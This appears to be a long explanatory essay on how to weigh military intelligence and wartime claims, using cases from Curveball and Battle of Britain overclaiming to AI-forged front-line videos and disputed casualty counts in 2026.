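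President Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman to find out what had gone wrong. Its 2005 report traced the supposed corroboration to its sources. One of the other three sources had come through an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled him a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts went on using it. Another source took back his account in October 2003. The agency considered it the Germans' job to check Curveball himself.

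Most of this was one man's account, spread over a hundred reports. This was not circular reporting, in which a report is repeated by others and then mistaken for independent confirmation of itself, but it would have misled a reader who counted reports in the same way.

The commission also found that analysts already had evidence against Curveball's account. Satellite photographs from 2001 showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used to enter and leave one site. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them, reasoning much as Earl Warren did about the missing sabotage. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed to have started work on the programme. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

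In the spring of 2003 troops found two trailers in Iraq, and in May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that they were biological weapons plants, partly because they resembled what Curveball had described. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search team, later concluded that they had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. Analysts had used Curveball's report to help interpret the trailers, so the trailers were not independent evidence for it.

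### Grading sources from A to F and reports from 1 to 6

Intelligence services have a standard way to record how far they trust a report, called the Admiralty code because British naval intelligence developed it around the start of the Second World War. NATO uses a version of it. An officer grades the source and the information separately.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
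| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Under NATO's definition, an officer can give a report a 1 only if he is certain that its information comes from a different source than what was already on file. Otherwise, the best grade he can give is a 2, however many reports agree.

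The two grades are meant to be separate, so that a report from a reliable source can still be graded doubtful. In practice officers tend to merge them. When Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from a US Army exercise in the 1960s, they found that most had matching grades, from A1 through B2 to C3. Samet (1975) asked army officers what probabilities they attached to the grades. Their answers for the same grade varied widely, and they paid more attention to the number than to the letter.

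Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) tested professional intelligence analysts in two experiments, of 25 and 27 people. Each analyst saw every pairing of letter and number and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. The analysts treated the first three steps of each scale as favourable, the next two as unfavourable, and "cannot be judged" as in between. When letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, the analysts agreed less with one another and with their own earlier answers.

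These groups were small, but the result matters because officers most need help interpreting the conflicting grades. An A5 means that a trusted source has told an improbable story, like Hume's Cato, whereas a B2 mostly means that nothing is surprising. In a 2019 article, Irwin and Mandel also objected that a source's reliability is not one fixed quality, since the same person may know a great deal about artillery and nothing about politics. The code also omits how likely the report would have been if it were false, which a reader needs for a likelihood ratio. A completely reliable official who accurately passes on an army's boast deserves an A, but his reliability does not make the boast stronger evidence.

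### Video that anyone can place on a map

People can check some evidence without trusting the person who supplies it. A viewer can often find where a video was filmed by comparing its road bends, rooflines and rows of trees with satellite pictures until only one place fits. Analysts call this geolocation.

Dating a video is harder. If it shows damage that is absent from last week's satellite picture, it was filmed after that picture was taken. Shadows narrow down the season and the hour. At noon in eastern Ukraine, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow of just under five metres in early July and about thirty metres in late December.

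The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the fighting in Ukraine every day, works largely from such footage, which can be out of date. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 3, 2026* (2026) includes a clip that had been online since 18 June but that analysts had only just located, and another, published on 29 June, that was probably filmed the previous winter. Confirming where a video was filmed therefore does not show that the events in it are recent.

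Armies choose which footage to release, and there may be no footage of a street without drones overhead. A geolocated clip of three soldiers shows that they reached that spot, but not whether they were still alive an hour later.

### Satellite pictures

Satellites can observe places that reporters cannot visit, and their operators don't need a local source. The same is largely true of data that people leave behind by accident. CJR noted that in February 2022, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California spotted the Russian invasion before Putin announced it, from what looked like a traffic jam on Google Maps.

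Pictures are most useful for checking reports of damage. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026) reports that satellite imagery indicated that a Ukrainian cruise missile strike in June 2026 had destroyed parts of two buildings at an arms factory in Volgograd. Damage to the buildings does not show how much production the factory lost. Pictures can also establish dates, as they did for the bodies in the streets of Bucha, outside Kyiv.

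Somebody also selects which images to publish. CJR pointed out in 2022 that some of the companies supplying images to news outlets also had contracts with the US military.

Even undisputed physical evidence can fit two conflicting accounts. In June 2026 a strike damaged the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery, and Russia's defence ministry blamed a Patriot, an American-made interceptor missile used by Ukraine. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026* (2026) reports the response of Ukraine's air force spokesman. He accepted that pieces of a Ukrainian interceptor might be on the ground, since one had probably shot down a Russian missile, but said investigators had found that a Russian drone hit the monastery. Interceptor fragments were likely to fall on Kyiv that night whichever account was true, so finding them did little to show which was. Drone parts inside the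 damaged building would be much stronger evidence that a drone hit it.

### Counting wrecks

The Dutch analysts Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans, who ran the website Oryx, used images to count equipment losses. From the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they and their helpers listed each tank, gun or vehicle that either side had lost if a photograph or video showed the loss. They classed each loss as destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured, and linked each entry to its image so that anyone could challenge the entry.

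A list of tank losses compiled from photographs and video gives an approximate minimum, since it leaves out any tank that burned where nobody was filming. The gap between the list and the real total is unknown and can change over time, for example when more drones carry cameras. The list can also overcount, because the compilers may count one wreck twice if it was photographed from different angles. They can also credit a wreck to the wrong side, because both armies use tanks of the same Soviet design.

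Comparing the two sides' losses therefore takes more care than reading one side's figure. If Ukrainians film 80% of Russian wrecks, Russians film 50% of Ukrainian ones, and each side loses 1,000 tanks, the list would show 800 Russian losses and 500 Ukrainian ones. The nearest equivalents for soldiers are obituaries and death registers, which also have gaps.

### Serial numbers

The statisticians who estimated German tank production in the Second World War could do more than set a minimum, because serial numbers on captured tanks also hold information about unseen tanks. The rule that gave 71 for five captured tanks is m + m/k − 1, where *k* is the number of captured tanks and *m* is the highest serial number among them. With four captured tanks and the same highest serial number, 60, it gives 74.

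When the highest of four captured serials is 60, the 56 unseen numbers below it fall into four gaps, one beneath each captured serial. The average gap is 56/4 = 14 numbers. If the captures are random, the gap between the highest captured serial and the last tank built should on average be about as long, so the estimate adds 14 to 60.

An estimate from four captured tanks still has a wide margin of error. If the Germans had built 125 tanks, there would have been about a 5% chance that all four captured ones had serial numbers of 60 or below, so a total that large is unlikely but possible. The margin shrinks quickly as more tanks are captured.

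After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the estimates of monthly tank production with German records (*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, 1947).

| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The first statistical estimate was nearly 40% too high, but the conventional intelligence estimate was off by a factor of eight. The figure of "about 50 times more accurate" that the forum reader quoted in 2022 fits June 1941, when the statistical estimate was off by 27 tanks and the intelligence estimate by 1,279. Before the Normandy landings, analysts applied a similar method to the wheels of two captured Panther tanks. They used marks on the wheels to work out how many moulds the factories were using, and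 from this estimated that Germany had made 270 Panthers in February 1944. The number in the records was 276.

Captured tanks are not always a random sample, though. If the newest tanks were all in another theatre, the estimate would be too low. An army that knew the enemy was analysing its serial numbers could skip or scramble them. Serial numbers can also help answer only a few of the questions that arise in a war.

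### Forged images

Until recently, a video of a soldier raising a flag in a village proved at least that a soldier had got there. From September 2025, some Russian troops slipped into places they did not hold so they could film themselves with flags, because outside analysts used such clips to draw their maps. In June 2026, Russian sources began posting clips in which software had added the soldier. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) counts at least 35 suspected cases between 1 June and 30 August.

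Geolocation does not catch these forgeries, because the makers inserted people and flags into real footage of the real village. Some bloggers supplied maps to help viewers confirm the location. ISW advises looking at the soldiers instead. In a clip from Bilyi Kolodyaz, in Kharkiv region, a serviceman was far too tall and then vanished. In another, a flag melted into a roof. Other signs were mismatched shadows, and jump cuts or sudden zooms that kept the soldiers on screen only briefly.

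Commercial detection software confidently flagged at least 10 of the 35 videos as forgeries. If all 35 were forged and the software caught only 10, it missed about 71% of them. Even if it never flags a real video, a genuine clip is then only about 1.4 times (1/0.71) as likely to pass as a forged one. A pass is therefore roughly as informative as the attackers' announcement in the town example.

Some of the best evidence came from the Russian side. Russian and Ukrainian sources both pointed out that the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip was false, and one Russian source claimed that a senior commander had dismissed the regiment's commander over it. ISW thinks that individual units and bloggers did most of the forging, and some of them may have wanted to show their superiors that they had met a deadline. If so, the videos also deceived the Russian command.

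Forgery was already common in the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, although the aim was often just to get attention. BBC Verify (2025), in *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, found that the three most viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. One fake picture showed an Israeli fighter jet lying in the desert, with bystanders as big as the vehicles. Forgers do not need AI, since a popular clip of another jet being destroyed came from a flight simulator game.

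Satellite pictures may be the next kind of evidence to become less reliable. ISW reports that users of an AI tool in Google Earth have got round its rules and produced false images of military sites. A same-day image from a second satellite company would be a sensible check, provided the two images come from different satellites.

Forgeries also make genuine footage weaker evidence, and they let people dismiss real videos as fake. In early July 2026, ISW could not determine whether much of the Russian footage from the front was unaltered.

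### Did Russia take Kostiantynivka?

All of these checks applied to a claim Russia made in the summer of 2026. On 3 July Russian commanders told President Putin on camera that they had captured Kostiantynivka, a city in the Donetsk region of eastern Ukraine. The defence ministry published at least ten clips of soldiers with flags, and commanders named the factories and churches that their battalions had stormed.

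The detail added little, because a staff officer could have taken it from a street map. The army's track record counted against the claim. In November 2025 the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that Russia had taken another city, Kupyansk. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front line, showed most of Kupyansk still in Ukrainian hands (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Ukraine denies Russia's claim to have captured key city of Kupyansk*, 2025). The following month Gerasimov claimed that Russia held half of Kostiantynivka, while ISW estimated about 5% (encyclopaedia article *Battle of Kostiantynivka*).

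ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 4, 2026* (2026) compares Russian claims with the available evidence for the whole front. Putin said that his forces had seized 133 settlements since January. ISW had evidence of Russian troops in 64, including those they had only partly entered. On those figures, about half of the announced captures were false, though ISW may have missed some. Given that record, one more announcement should not have changed a reader's beliefs much.

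ISW asked what else ought to have been visible if Russia really held the city.

| If Russia held Kostiantynivka | What ISW had found by 4 July |
|---|---|
| Ukraine would be striking Russian positions in every district, and some strikes would appear on video | Footage of strikes in only some districts |
| Russian vehicles, mortars and guns would be operating in the city | No footage of any |
| Soldiers could film at leisure | Clips of one man or a few, often cut short |
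| Russian sources would agree that the Ukrainians had gone | Russian commanders and military bloggers still placed Ukrainian troops in the city |

The first two rows are arguments from silence. They carry weight because ISW normally sees such footage where Russia has advanced. The last row is stronger evidence because it amounts to an admission against interest. Russian officers had no reason to invent Ukrainian defenders in a city their president had just declared captured. A video from 29 June also showed Russian guns shelling a Ukrainian position in the forest north of the city. Armies try not to shell their own men, so Russia probably had nobody there.

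Ukraine's denials were much weaker evidence, because Kyiv would have denied the loss for some time whether or not the city had fallen. Its estimates of Russian numbers are slightly more credible because they were awkward for Ukraine. By mid-June the general whose corps was defending the city estimated that between 93 and 153 Russian soldiers were inside it, and other Ukrainian soldiers told a news site that there were up to 250. The general also said that Russian commanders had already reported the city taken and were now attacking to make the reports true. He had an interest in saying so, and nobody outside the Russian army can check it, but it would explain how a false claim could reach Putin without his inventing it.

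Several news organisations called the Russian claim false, but their reports were not independent of one another. *Putin's false claim of the capture of one Ukrainian town* (Paton Walsh, Butenko and Tarasova-Markina, 2026) used DeepState's maps, geolocated videos and the testimony of Ukrainian troops, and ISW also drew on geolocated footage and Ukrainian statements. The CNN team also made two journeys of its own. In July 2025 its reporters found busy streets and an open market. In May 2026 they had to walk most of the last five kilometres to the outskirts, hiding from drones in the bushes. Neither visit could show who held the city in July.

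The word "taken" caused part of the confusion. Two days before the announcement, ISW estimated that Russian troops were in 36.98% of the city, but in much of that area small groups had slipped between Ukrainian positions without controlling anything. Nobody can measure troop presence to two decimal places in a ruined city where both armies hide in cellars. The percentage also gives little indication of who can move, bring in supplies or stay, and a reader would do better to ask which of these a claim refers to.

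Russia's claim to hold Kostiantynivka was false when Russia made it, but the city was in real danger. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 29, 2026* (2026) described a deteriorating situation with the two armies' positions mixed together. Around the same time, Radio Svoboda's *Костянтинівку «вже фактично втратили», Краматорськ і Слов'янськ армія РФ «рівняє з землею»* (2026) carried in its headline the opinion that Ukraine had in effect already lost the city. The evidence refuted only Russia's claim to hold the city already, so a reader who concluded that the city was safe would also have been wrong.

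In November Russia asked for a pause in the fighting in Kostiantynivka. *Russia asks for a pause in the Donbas city of Kostiantynivka* (Zoria, 2026) described the city as ruined but still held by Ukraine, with both armies in the same streets. Whatever Russia wanted from the pause, it would have had no opposing troops there to make a truce with if it had controlled the city since July.

TSN's *Найскладніша ситуація на фронті* (2026) reports that on 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, denied that Ukraine had lost control but said that his forces had not yet stabilised the situation. According to h.ua's *Драпатий назвав Костянтинівку найскладнішою ситуацією на фронті* (2026), he said that Ukraine firmly held the northern part and that the two sides had roughly equal numbers of troops in the city. What he said about the Russian presence deserves belief because it was against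 his interest to admit it. He also said that Ukraine has enough troops to clear the city, but a commander would say that whether or not it was true.

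## How accurate have armies' claims about losses been?

Within weeks, outsiders could test Russia's claim that it held Kostiantynivka, because an army that holds a city behaves differently from one that does not. Claims about enemy losses take longer to test. Pilots who say they shot down fifty bombers cannot visit the enemy's airfields to count the ones that returned. The best evidence is usually the enemy's own records, which historians get to read only after the war, if at all. The records they have read usually show overclaiming, which means reporting more enemy losses than occurred, by error or by design.

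### Why honest pilots claim too many aircraft

On 15 September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the British authorities announced that they had shot down 185 German aircraft. The records of the Luftwaffe, the German air force, show about 60 losses. Winston Churchill, the prime minister at the time, gave the figure as 56 in his memoirs. Historians trust the German records because the Luftwaffe used them to replace lost aircraft, so a unit that hid its losses would have received too few replacements.

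German claims were no better, and the problem continued after 1940.

| Date | Who made the claim | Aircraft claimed | Losses in the other side's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 1940 | One German fighter unit | 12 | 1, in a collision |
| 18 August 1940 | Luftwaffe | 147 | 68 |
| 18 August 1940 | Royal Air Force (RAF) | 144 | 69 |
| 15 September 1940 | RAF | 185 | 60 |
| June to December 1941 | RAF, over northern Europe | 711 | 103, in the two main German fighter wings |
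| 9 October 1942 | US bomber crews, over France | 56 | 1 |
| 2 March 1943 | Allied and Japanese pilots, 3 claims each | 6 | 0 |

Most of these airmen probably believed their claims. Suppose that fighters shoot down 20 bombers, and that two pilots fire at each bomber just before it falls. Both pilots claim it, which makes 40 claims. Another 30 bombers dive into cloud trailing smoke and get home, but pilots believe they have destroyed half of them and make 15 more claims. The air force then announces 55 victories when the enemy has lost 20 aircraft. Several British fighters fired at a Dornier bomber that crashed at Victoria Station in London on 15 September, and more than one pilot claimed it.

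Bomber crews had a worse problem, because dozens of gunners in a formation could fire at the same fighter. German fighters often rolled over and dived away after an attack, and their exhaust smoke made them look on fire. President Roosevelt repeated the American claims of October 1942 in a national broadcast.

False totals did most harm when commanders used them to work out how many aircraft the enemy had left. German intelligence estimated British strength, added new production and subtracted the claimed losses. In mid-August 1940 it concluded that the RAF had about 300 serviceable fighters, but the RAF had more than twice as many. The analysts had also underestimated British production. Such errors build up because each day's false victories stay in the running total. On 15 September, German crews who had heard that the RAF was nearly finished met hundreds of fighters over London.

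Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's fighters, reportedly answered doubts about the conflicting British and German figures by saying that if the German ones were right, the Germans would be in London within a week. This was a good test of the German claims because anyone could soon see whether the prediction came true, but it didn't show that Dowding's own figures were right.

### What confirmation rules achieved

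Air forces knew about overclaiming and made rules to limit it. The US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from Britain, counted an enemy aircraft in flight as destroyed only if someone saw it crash, break up, become engulfed in flames or come down in friendly territory, or saw the whole crew bail out. The Luftwaffe required film or a witness for each victory and in principle credited it to one pilot.

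The rules for confirming claims helped reduce errors. After a review, the Americans cut their claims of German fighters destroyed on 9 October 1942 from 56 to 21, though the Germans had lost only one. German archives show that Luftwaffe officials approved about 90% of the claims they received, including some that had no witnesses but came from pilots with established records, so their check probably removed few mistakes.

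Requiring a witness to confirm a pilot's claim was a weaker check than it might seem. The witness was often the pilot's wingman, who saw the same smoke from nearly the same angle and was likely to make the same mistake. Two pilots who had fired at the same bomber could also each produce a witness who correctly reported that it had crashed, so one loss could be counted twice.

Counting wrecks was a better check, but only the side that held the ground could do it. Churchill's memoirs put British claims for the whole Battle of Britain at 2,698 and German losses at 1,733, or about 1.6 claims per loss. In the second half of 1941 the RAF was fighting over German-held territory, and the table gives nearly seven claims per loss. Some of the aircraft it shot down may have belonged to other German units, but this is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

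### The victory off Formosa

In October 1944 American carriers attacked Japanese airfields on Formosa, now Taiwan, and Japanese aircraft attacked the fleet in return for several days. Imperial General Headquarters then announced that the aircraft had sunk 11 aircraft carriers, two battleships and three cruisers, and had damaged eight more carriers. According to American records, they sank no ships. They crippled two cruisers, the *Canberra* and the *Houston*, and did lighter damage to others. The American force had 17 fast carriers, two fewer than the Japanese said they had sunk or damaged.

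Many Japanese crews were inexperienced and attacked at dusk or at night, when a burning aircraft on the water could look like a burning ship. Many of the men who might have corrected the reports had been killed. Shigeru Fukudome, the admiral in charge on Formosa, later recalled applauding as aircraft fell in a battle overhead, then realising that they were his own.

Each headquarters then passed the reported successes up. Eizo Hori, an army intelligence officer, wrote decades later that he had questioned returning airmen, found that they could not explain how they knew a ship had sunk, and cabled his doubts to Tokyo without effect. His account flatters him, so it deserves some caution. But the navy also had reason to doubt the reports, because its reconnaissance aircraft soon sighted American carriers still afloat, and it did not share its doubts with the army.

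The Japanese army had planned to fight its decisive land battle for the Philippines on Luzon, the main island. When the Americans landed on the smaller island of Leyte on 20 October, commanders in Tokyo decided to fight there instead, largely because they believed that the American carriers were gone. General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the commander in the Philippines, objected but had to obey. American aircraft sank many of the ships carrying his reinforcements, and most of the soldiers who reached Leyte died there. Dowding's test would have led the commanders in Tokyo to ask how a fleet that had supposedly just lost 11 carriers could cover a major landing within days.

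### Counting bodies in Vietnam

Unlike the airmen over Formosa, who had little chance to see what they had hit, American soldiers in Vietnam could often examine the dead. Their counts were still unreliable because their commanders wanted high numbers. The US Army was trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, could replace them. Captured ground meant little under that strategy, so the army measured progress by the "body count", and an officer's reputation could depend on it.

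In a 1970 US Army study, young officers said that superiors gave them quotas for enemy dead and sent them back to recount until they had enough. In a survey published in 1977, 61% of the American generals who replied said that the count was often inflated. After one battle in Vietnam in June 1967, an American company had lost nearly 80 men and its survivors had found about ten enemy bodies, but the official count was 475.

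American units in Vietnam also counted civilians as enemy soldiers. The marine officer Philip Caputo recalled the rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC", meaning Viet Cong. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the army reported more than 10,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. Guerrillas carry away the weapons of their dead, which would explain part of the gap, but the army's own inspector general estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians.

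The Pentagon's total for enemy dead in the Vietnam War from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765. Its own officials thought this should be cut by 30%, to roughly 666,000. Vietnam's defence ministry later gave 849,018 military dead between 1955 and 1975, about a third of them from causes other than combat, which leaves about 566,000 combat deaths. More than 300,000 soldiers are still missing, and it is unclear whether the ministry's total includes them. If it does, the Pentagon's total was nearly 70% too high, but if it does not, and nearly all of the missing died in combat, the Pentagon's total was only about 10% too high.

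A wartime total can therefore be fairly close to the truth even if many of the reports behind it were false. The American count included civilians and invented bodies, but it often left out enemy soldiers who were killed by bombing or buried by their comrades. Nobody could have relied on these errors to cancel out, and in a single operation they often did not.

### Tanks in Kosovo

Battle damage assessment is the military term for finding out what an attack achieved. Analysts try to establish what physical damage the weapon did, whether the target still works, and how far the damage has weakened the larger system it belongs to. Pilots who attack from high altitude can rarely judge even the physical damage.

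In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. Investigators could inspect what the bombs had hit once the campaign ended, but the counts of destroyed tanks still differ by a factor of nine.

| Who counted | Tanks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | About 120 | Assessments made during the campaign |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | Wrecks, cockpit video, satellite images and witnesses |
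| US Air Force team, findings published by *Newsweek* in May 2000 | 14 | Wrecks the team found on the ground |
| Yugoslav army, 1999 | 13 | Its own statement |

*Newsweek* reported that the team had found evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes on equipment that NATO had counted as confirmed, and that the air force had suppressed this result. The Pentagon stood by NATO's September figure. NATO's investigators had found wrecks for only 26 of the 93 tanks NATO claimed, and those 26 included self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air.

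NATO replied that the Serbs had towed damaged vehicles away. They had time to remove some, because the agreement that ended the war gave them 11 days to leave, but they would have had to remove about five of every six wrecks to explain the gap between the two counts. The Yugoslav army had a motive to report a low number, but its figure agreed with that of an American team that had no motive to help it. The true figure was therefore probably much closer to 14 than to 93, though a count of wrecks gives only a minimum, as do the photographs of destroyed vehicles in Ukraine.

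Part of the explanation is that the Serbs built decoys, including dummy tanks and logs mounted on old truck wheels to look like guns. A bomb that hits a dummy produces the same cockpit video as one that hits a tank, so the video is strong evidence that the bomb hit something but much weaker evidence of what it hit. The Serbs kept their real tanks in barns and woods. The bombing left most of these tanks intact but made it dangerous to use them, which a count of wrecks doesn't show.

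### The Pentagon's count of its own dead

An army knows far more about its own losses than about the enemy's, so when it misstates its own, the error is less likely to be honest. It usually wants the number to look small. But after an air attack at Bluff Cove in the Falklands War of 1982, the British military misled the press into reporting 400 to 900 killed and wounded, when fewer than 50 men had died, so that Argentina would underestimate the coming assault. An army that reports heavy losses of its own is therefore not always admitting something it would rather hide.

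The counts for the 2026 war with Iran in the Defense Casualty Analysis System, the United States' official public database of its war dead, fell, recovered and then rose. *U.S. troops killed recently were moved from the Iran war death toll* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the database listed 18 dead and 482 wounded on 21 July. The next day it listed 14 dead and 420 wounded, although an official told the reporter that the true number of wounded had grown to well over 500. The four dead removed from the count were three soldiers from a base in Jordan that Iran had struck and one who died in Iraq during the controlled detonation of an Iranian drone.

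The Pentagon blamed "temporary data disruptions". By 26 July the four were back in a new category, "Overseas Operations", which covers casualties from 7 July onwards. Winkie, in *Iran war casualty count eclipses 600 as Pentagon quietly changes accounting*, adds the two categories and gets 18 dead and 624 wounded.

CNN had watched the totals change from minute to minute that week, which is some evidence for the Pentagon's explanation. But a random fault is unlikely to have removed exactly the four soldiers who had died since the fighting resumed. According to NOTUS's *The Pentagon Faces Questions After Casualties Disappeared From Public Tracker*, newspaper sources said the administration had decided to remove them from the count because they died after the April ceasefire.

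The administration had a legal motive to separate them. American law requires a president to end military operations after 60 days unless Congress authorises them, and the administration had told Congress that a new conflict began on 7 July. Both explanations may be partly true, since moving records between categories could itself have made the totals jump.

The count of wounded was already incomplete. On 20 July the Pentagon's spokesman said that nearly 100 more troops had been injured since 7 July, but according to ABC News' *Pentagon lowers count of Iran war dead and wounded* (2026), the database never showed that increase. A letter to the Pentagon, published by Senator Rosen's office (2026), raised the same discrepancy.

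In September *The Washington Post*, citing anonymous officials, reported that at least 22 US service members had died during the Iran war, when the Pentagon's database listed 18. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the report "a complete LIE", according to Reuters' *US troop deaths during Iran war exceed Pentagon count* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Is the Pentagon's public count of U.S. military deaths* (2026) notes that the newspaper published no list of names to compare with the database, and that one official said some of the extra deaths had no direct connection with the war.

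On 10 October the official US death toll in the Iran war stood at 21. Associated Press' *Pentagon raises official U.S. death toll during the Iran war* (2026) cites an unnamed defence official, who said the department now wanted to include every death in the region, not only combat deaths. One of the names it added was Major Sorffly Davius, who had died of a medical emergency in Kuwait on 6 March. The Intercept (2026) had pointed out in April that he was missing from the list.

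The September count left out at least one death that the Pentagon later included, so Hegseth's denial was at best misleading. That does not prove that the newspaper's figure of 22 was right. The total had reached 23 by the end of October, but *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026) reports that the last two were airmen, one of whom died from an illness and the other from a cause still under investigation. They may have died after the newspaper's report, in which case their deaths are not evidence for its figure.

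The Pentagon listed 11 deaths from enemy fire in both October totals. The argument was mostly about deaths from other causes, such as the six in the crash of a refuelling aircraft, and about which deaths belonged to the war. When an American soldier dies, the family holds a funeral and the local newspaper often reports it, so the Pentagon would find it hard to hide a death for long. It has much more freedom in choosing categories and in deciding who counts as wounded. Outsiders have far less evidence when a government keeps its military deaths secret, as Russia does in its war against Ukraine.

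### Discounting a new claim

A source's past overclaiming is an unreliable guide to how much to reduce its next claim, because the exaggeration varies. Officers in the Second World War often halved the figures they received. On 18 August 1940, halving the RAF's 144 claims would have given 72, very close to the 69 aircraft the Germans lost. Four weeks later, halving its 185 claims would have given about 93, over 50% too high. Halving the American claims of October 1942 would have given 28, when the true number was one.

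Suppose the RAF announces 90 victories and a reader knows its whole track record. The reader's estimate of the true number depends on which part of that record they use.

| Earlier record | Real losses ÷ claims | Estimate for the new claim of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Battle of Britain | 1,733 ÷ 2,698 = 0.64 | 58 |
| 15 September 1940 | 60 ÷ 185 = 0.32 | 29 |
| Over northern Europe, June to December 1941 | 103 ÷ 711 = 0.14 | 13 |

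The best guide to a new claim is the record of the most similar battle. If the fighting was over England and of ordinary size, the real number is probably nearer 58. For a huge battle over London, 29 is a better guess. In a large battle more pilots fire at each aircraft and fewer have time to watch it fall, so the share of claims that are true tends to drop on the days with the most dramatic announcements. The share drops further over enemy territory, where nobody can look for wrecks.

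Incentives also change the ratio of claimed to actual losses. A unit that starts to receive medals, leave or promotion for high counts will report more victories from the same fighting, and its old record will make it look more reliable than it now is. Discounting claims can also encourage exaggeration. If headquarters is known to halve every claim, a squadron that wins ten victories gets credit for five if it reports honestly and ten if it reports twenty.

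In the 1991 Gulf War, American staff officers counted only a third of the tanks that A-10 attack aircraft pilots claimed to have destroyed, and half of those claimed by F-111 crews, who had video of their strikes. Even so, congressional investigators later found that the military had estimated 388 tanks destroyed in three Iraqi divisions before the ground attack, while photographs supported only 166. The officers had guessed the discounts during the war, before anyone had reliable counts to base them on.

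Readers of war news have the same difficulty, because the enemy's records are still closed. They can estimate how much an army exaggerates from claims that have been checked, such as its announcements of captured towns, but it may exaggerate the number of tanks it has destroyed to a different degree. It is safer to turn a claim of 90 losses into a range, perhaps 15 to 60, than into one corrected number.

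## What did leaked records show about Russia's war dead?

In September 2022, seven months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, defence minister Sergei Shoigu put Russia's military deaths at 5,937. The ministry has not published a total since, according to YAC News' *Rosstat data hacked by Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow* (2026). For four years Russian officials dismissed outside estimates, and no complete official record was available to check them against. In November 2026 hackers gave journalists a copy of Russia's death records.

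### What each figure counted

The rival figures differed partly because they measured different things. Ukraine's General Staff publishes a daily running total of Russian losses, which stood at 1,552,840 on 11 October 2026. That total includes the wounded as well as the dead, as h.ua notes. For much of the war the General Staff described these soldiers as "liquidated", which made it easy to mistake the total for a death toll and reject it as absurd.

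Western estimates appeared occasionally, usually with little explanation. Britain's defence ministry said in June 2025 that Russia had suffered about a million casualties, including about 250,000 dead or missing. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated about 1.2 million casualties. Meduza's *Russia's military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) puts the dead among them at roughly 300,000.

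Meduza and Mediazona, two Russian news organisations in exile, explained their methods in detail. Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and a team of volunteers keep a named list of dead soldiers, compiled from relatives' posts, local news and statements by regional authorities. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) reports 292,000 names by 7 December 2026. Readers can now check a random sample of 384 entries. The selection depends on a random number that a public service generates at midnight, so the compilers cannot choose which entries readers check.

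The list misses soldiers whose families posted nothing, so the two outlets also used Russia's register of inheritance cases. Meduza's *Dead souls and counting* (2026) explains the method. For example, if the register shows 10,000 more cases for young men than it would in peacetime, and half of the soldiers on the named list have a case, the estimate is about 20,000 deaths. This assumes that dead soldiers missing from the list were as likely to leave a case as those on it. If only 40% of all dead soldiers left one, the true number would be 25,000.

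A soldier whose body has not been recovered may have no death record until a court declares him dead, which can take years. Meduza therefore took the 261,000 deaths it had estimated by its usual method and added about 90,000 soldiers whom courts had recognised as dead or missing. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Invisible veterans* (2026) gives the total as 352,000 at the end of 2025, excluding anyone reported missing after July of that year.

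| Figure | What it counts | Value and date |
|---|---|---|
| Russian defence ministry | Deaths it admitted | 5,937 (September 2022) |
| Ukrainian General Staff | Russians killed or wounded | 1,552,840 (11 October 2026) |
| British defence ministry | Dead or missing | About 250,000 (June 2025) |
| CSIS | Dead | Roughly 300,000 (January 2026) |
| List of names | Identified Russian citizens | 58,207 (July 2024); 95,323 (February 2025); 292,000 (December 2026) |
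| Inheritance register | Estimated deaths of Russian citizens | 120,000 (July 2024); over 160,000 (February 2025); 352,000 with court cases (end of 2025) |

### How 45 million records became 11.7 million deaths

On 1 November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and the pro-Ukrainian Silent Crow, announced they had broken into Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. A week later they gave journalists 29.7 million records of deaths since the start of 2021. On 15 November they added 15 million more records, running to 29 September 2026, from the system that carries records between government agencies. Each record gives details such as age, birthplace and cause of death, but no name.

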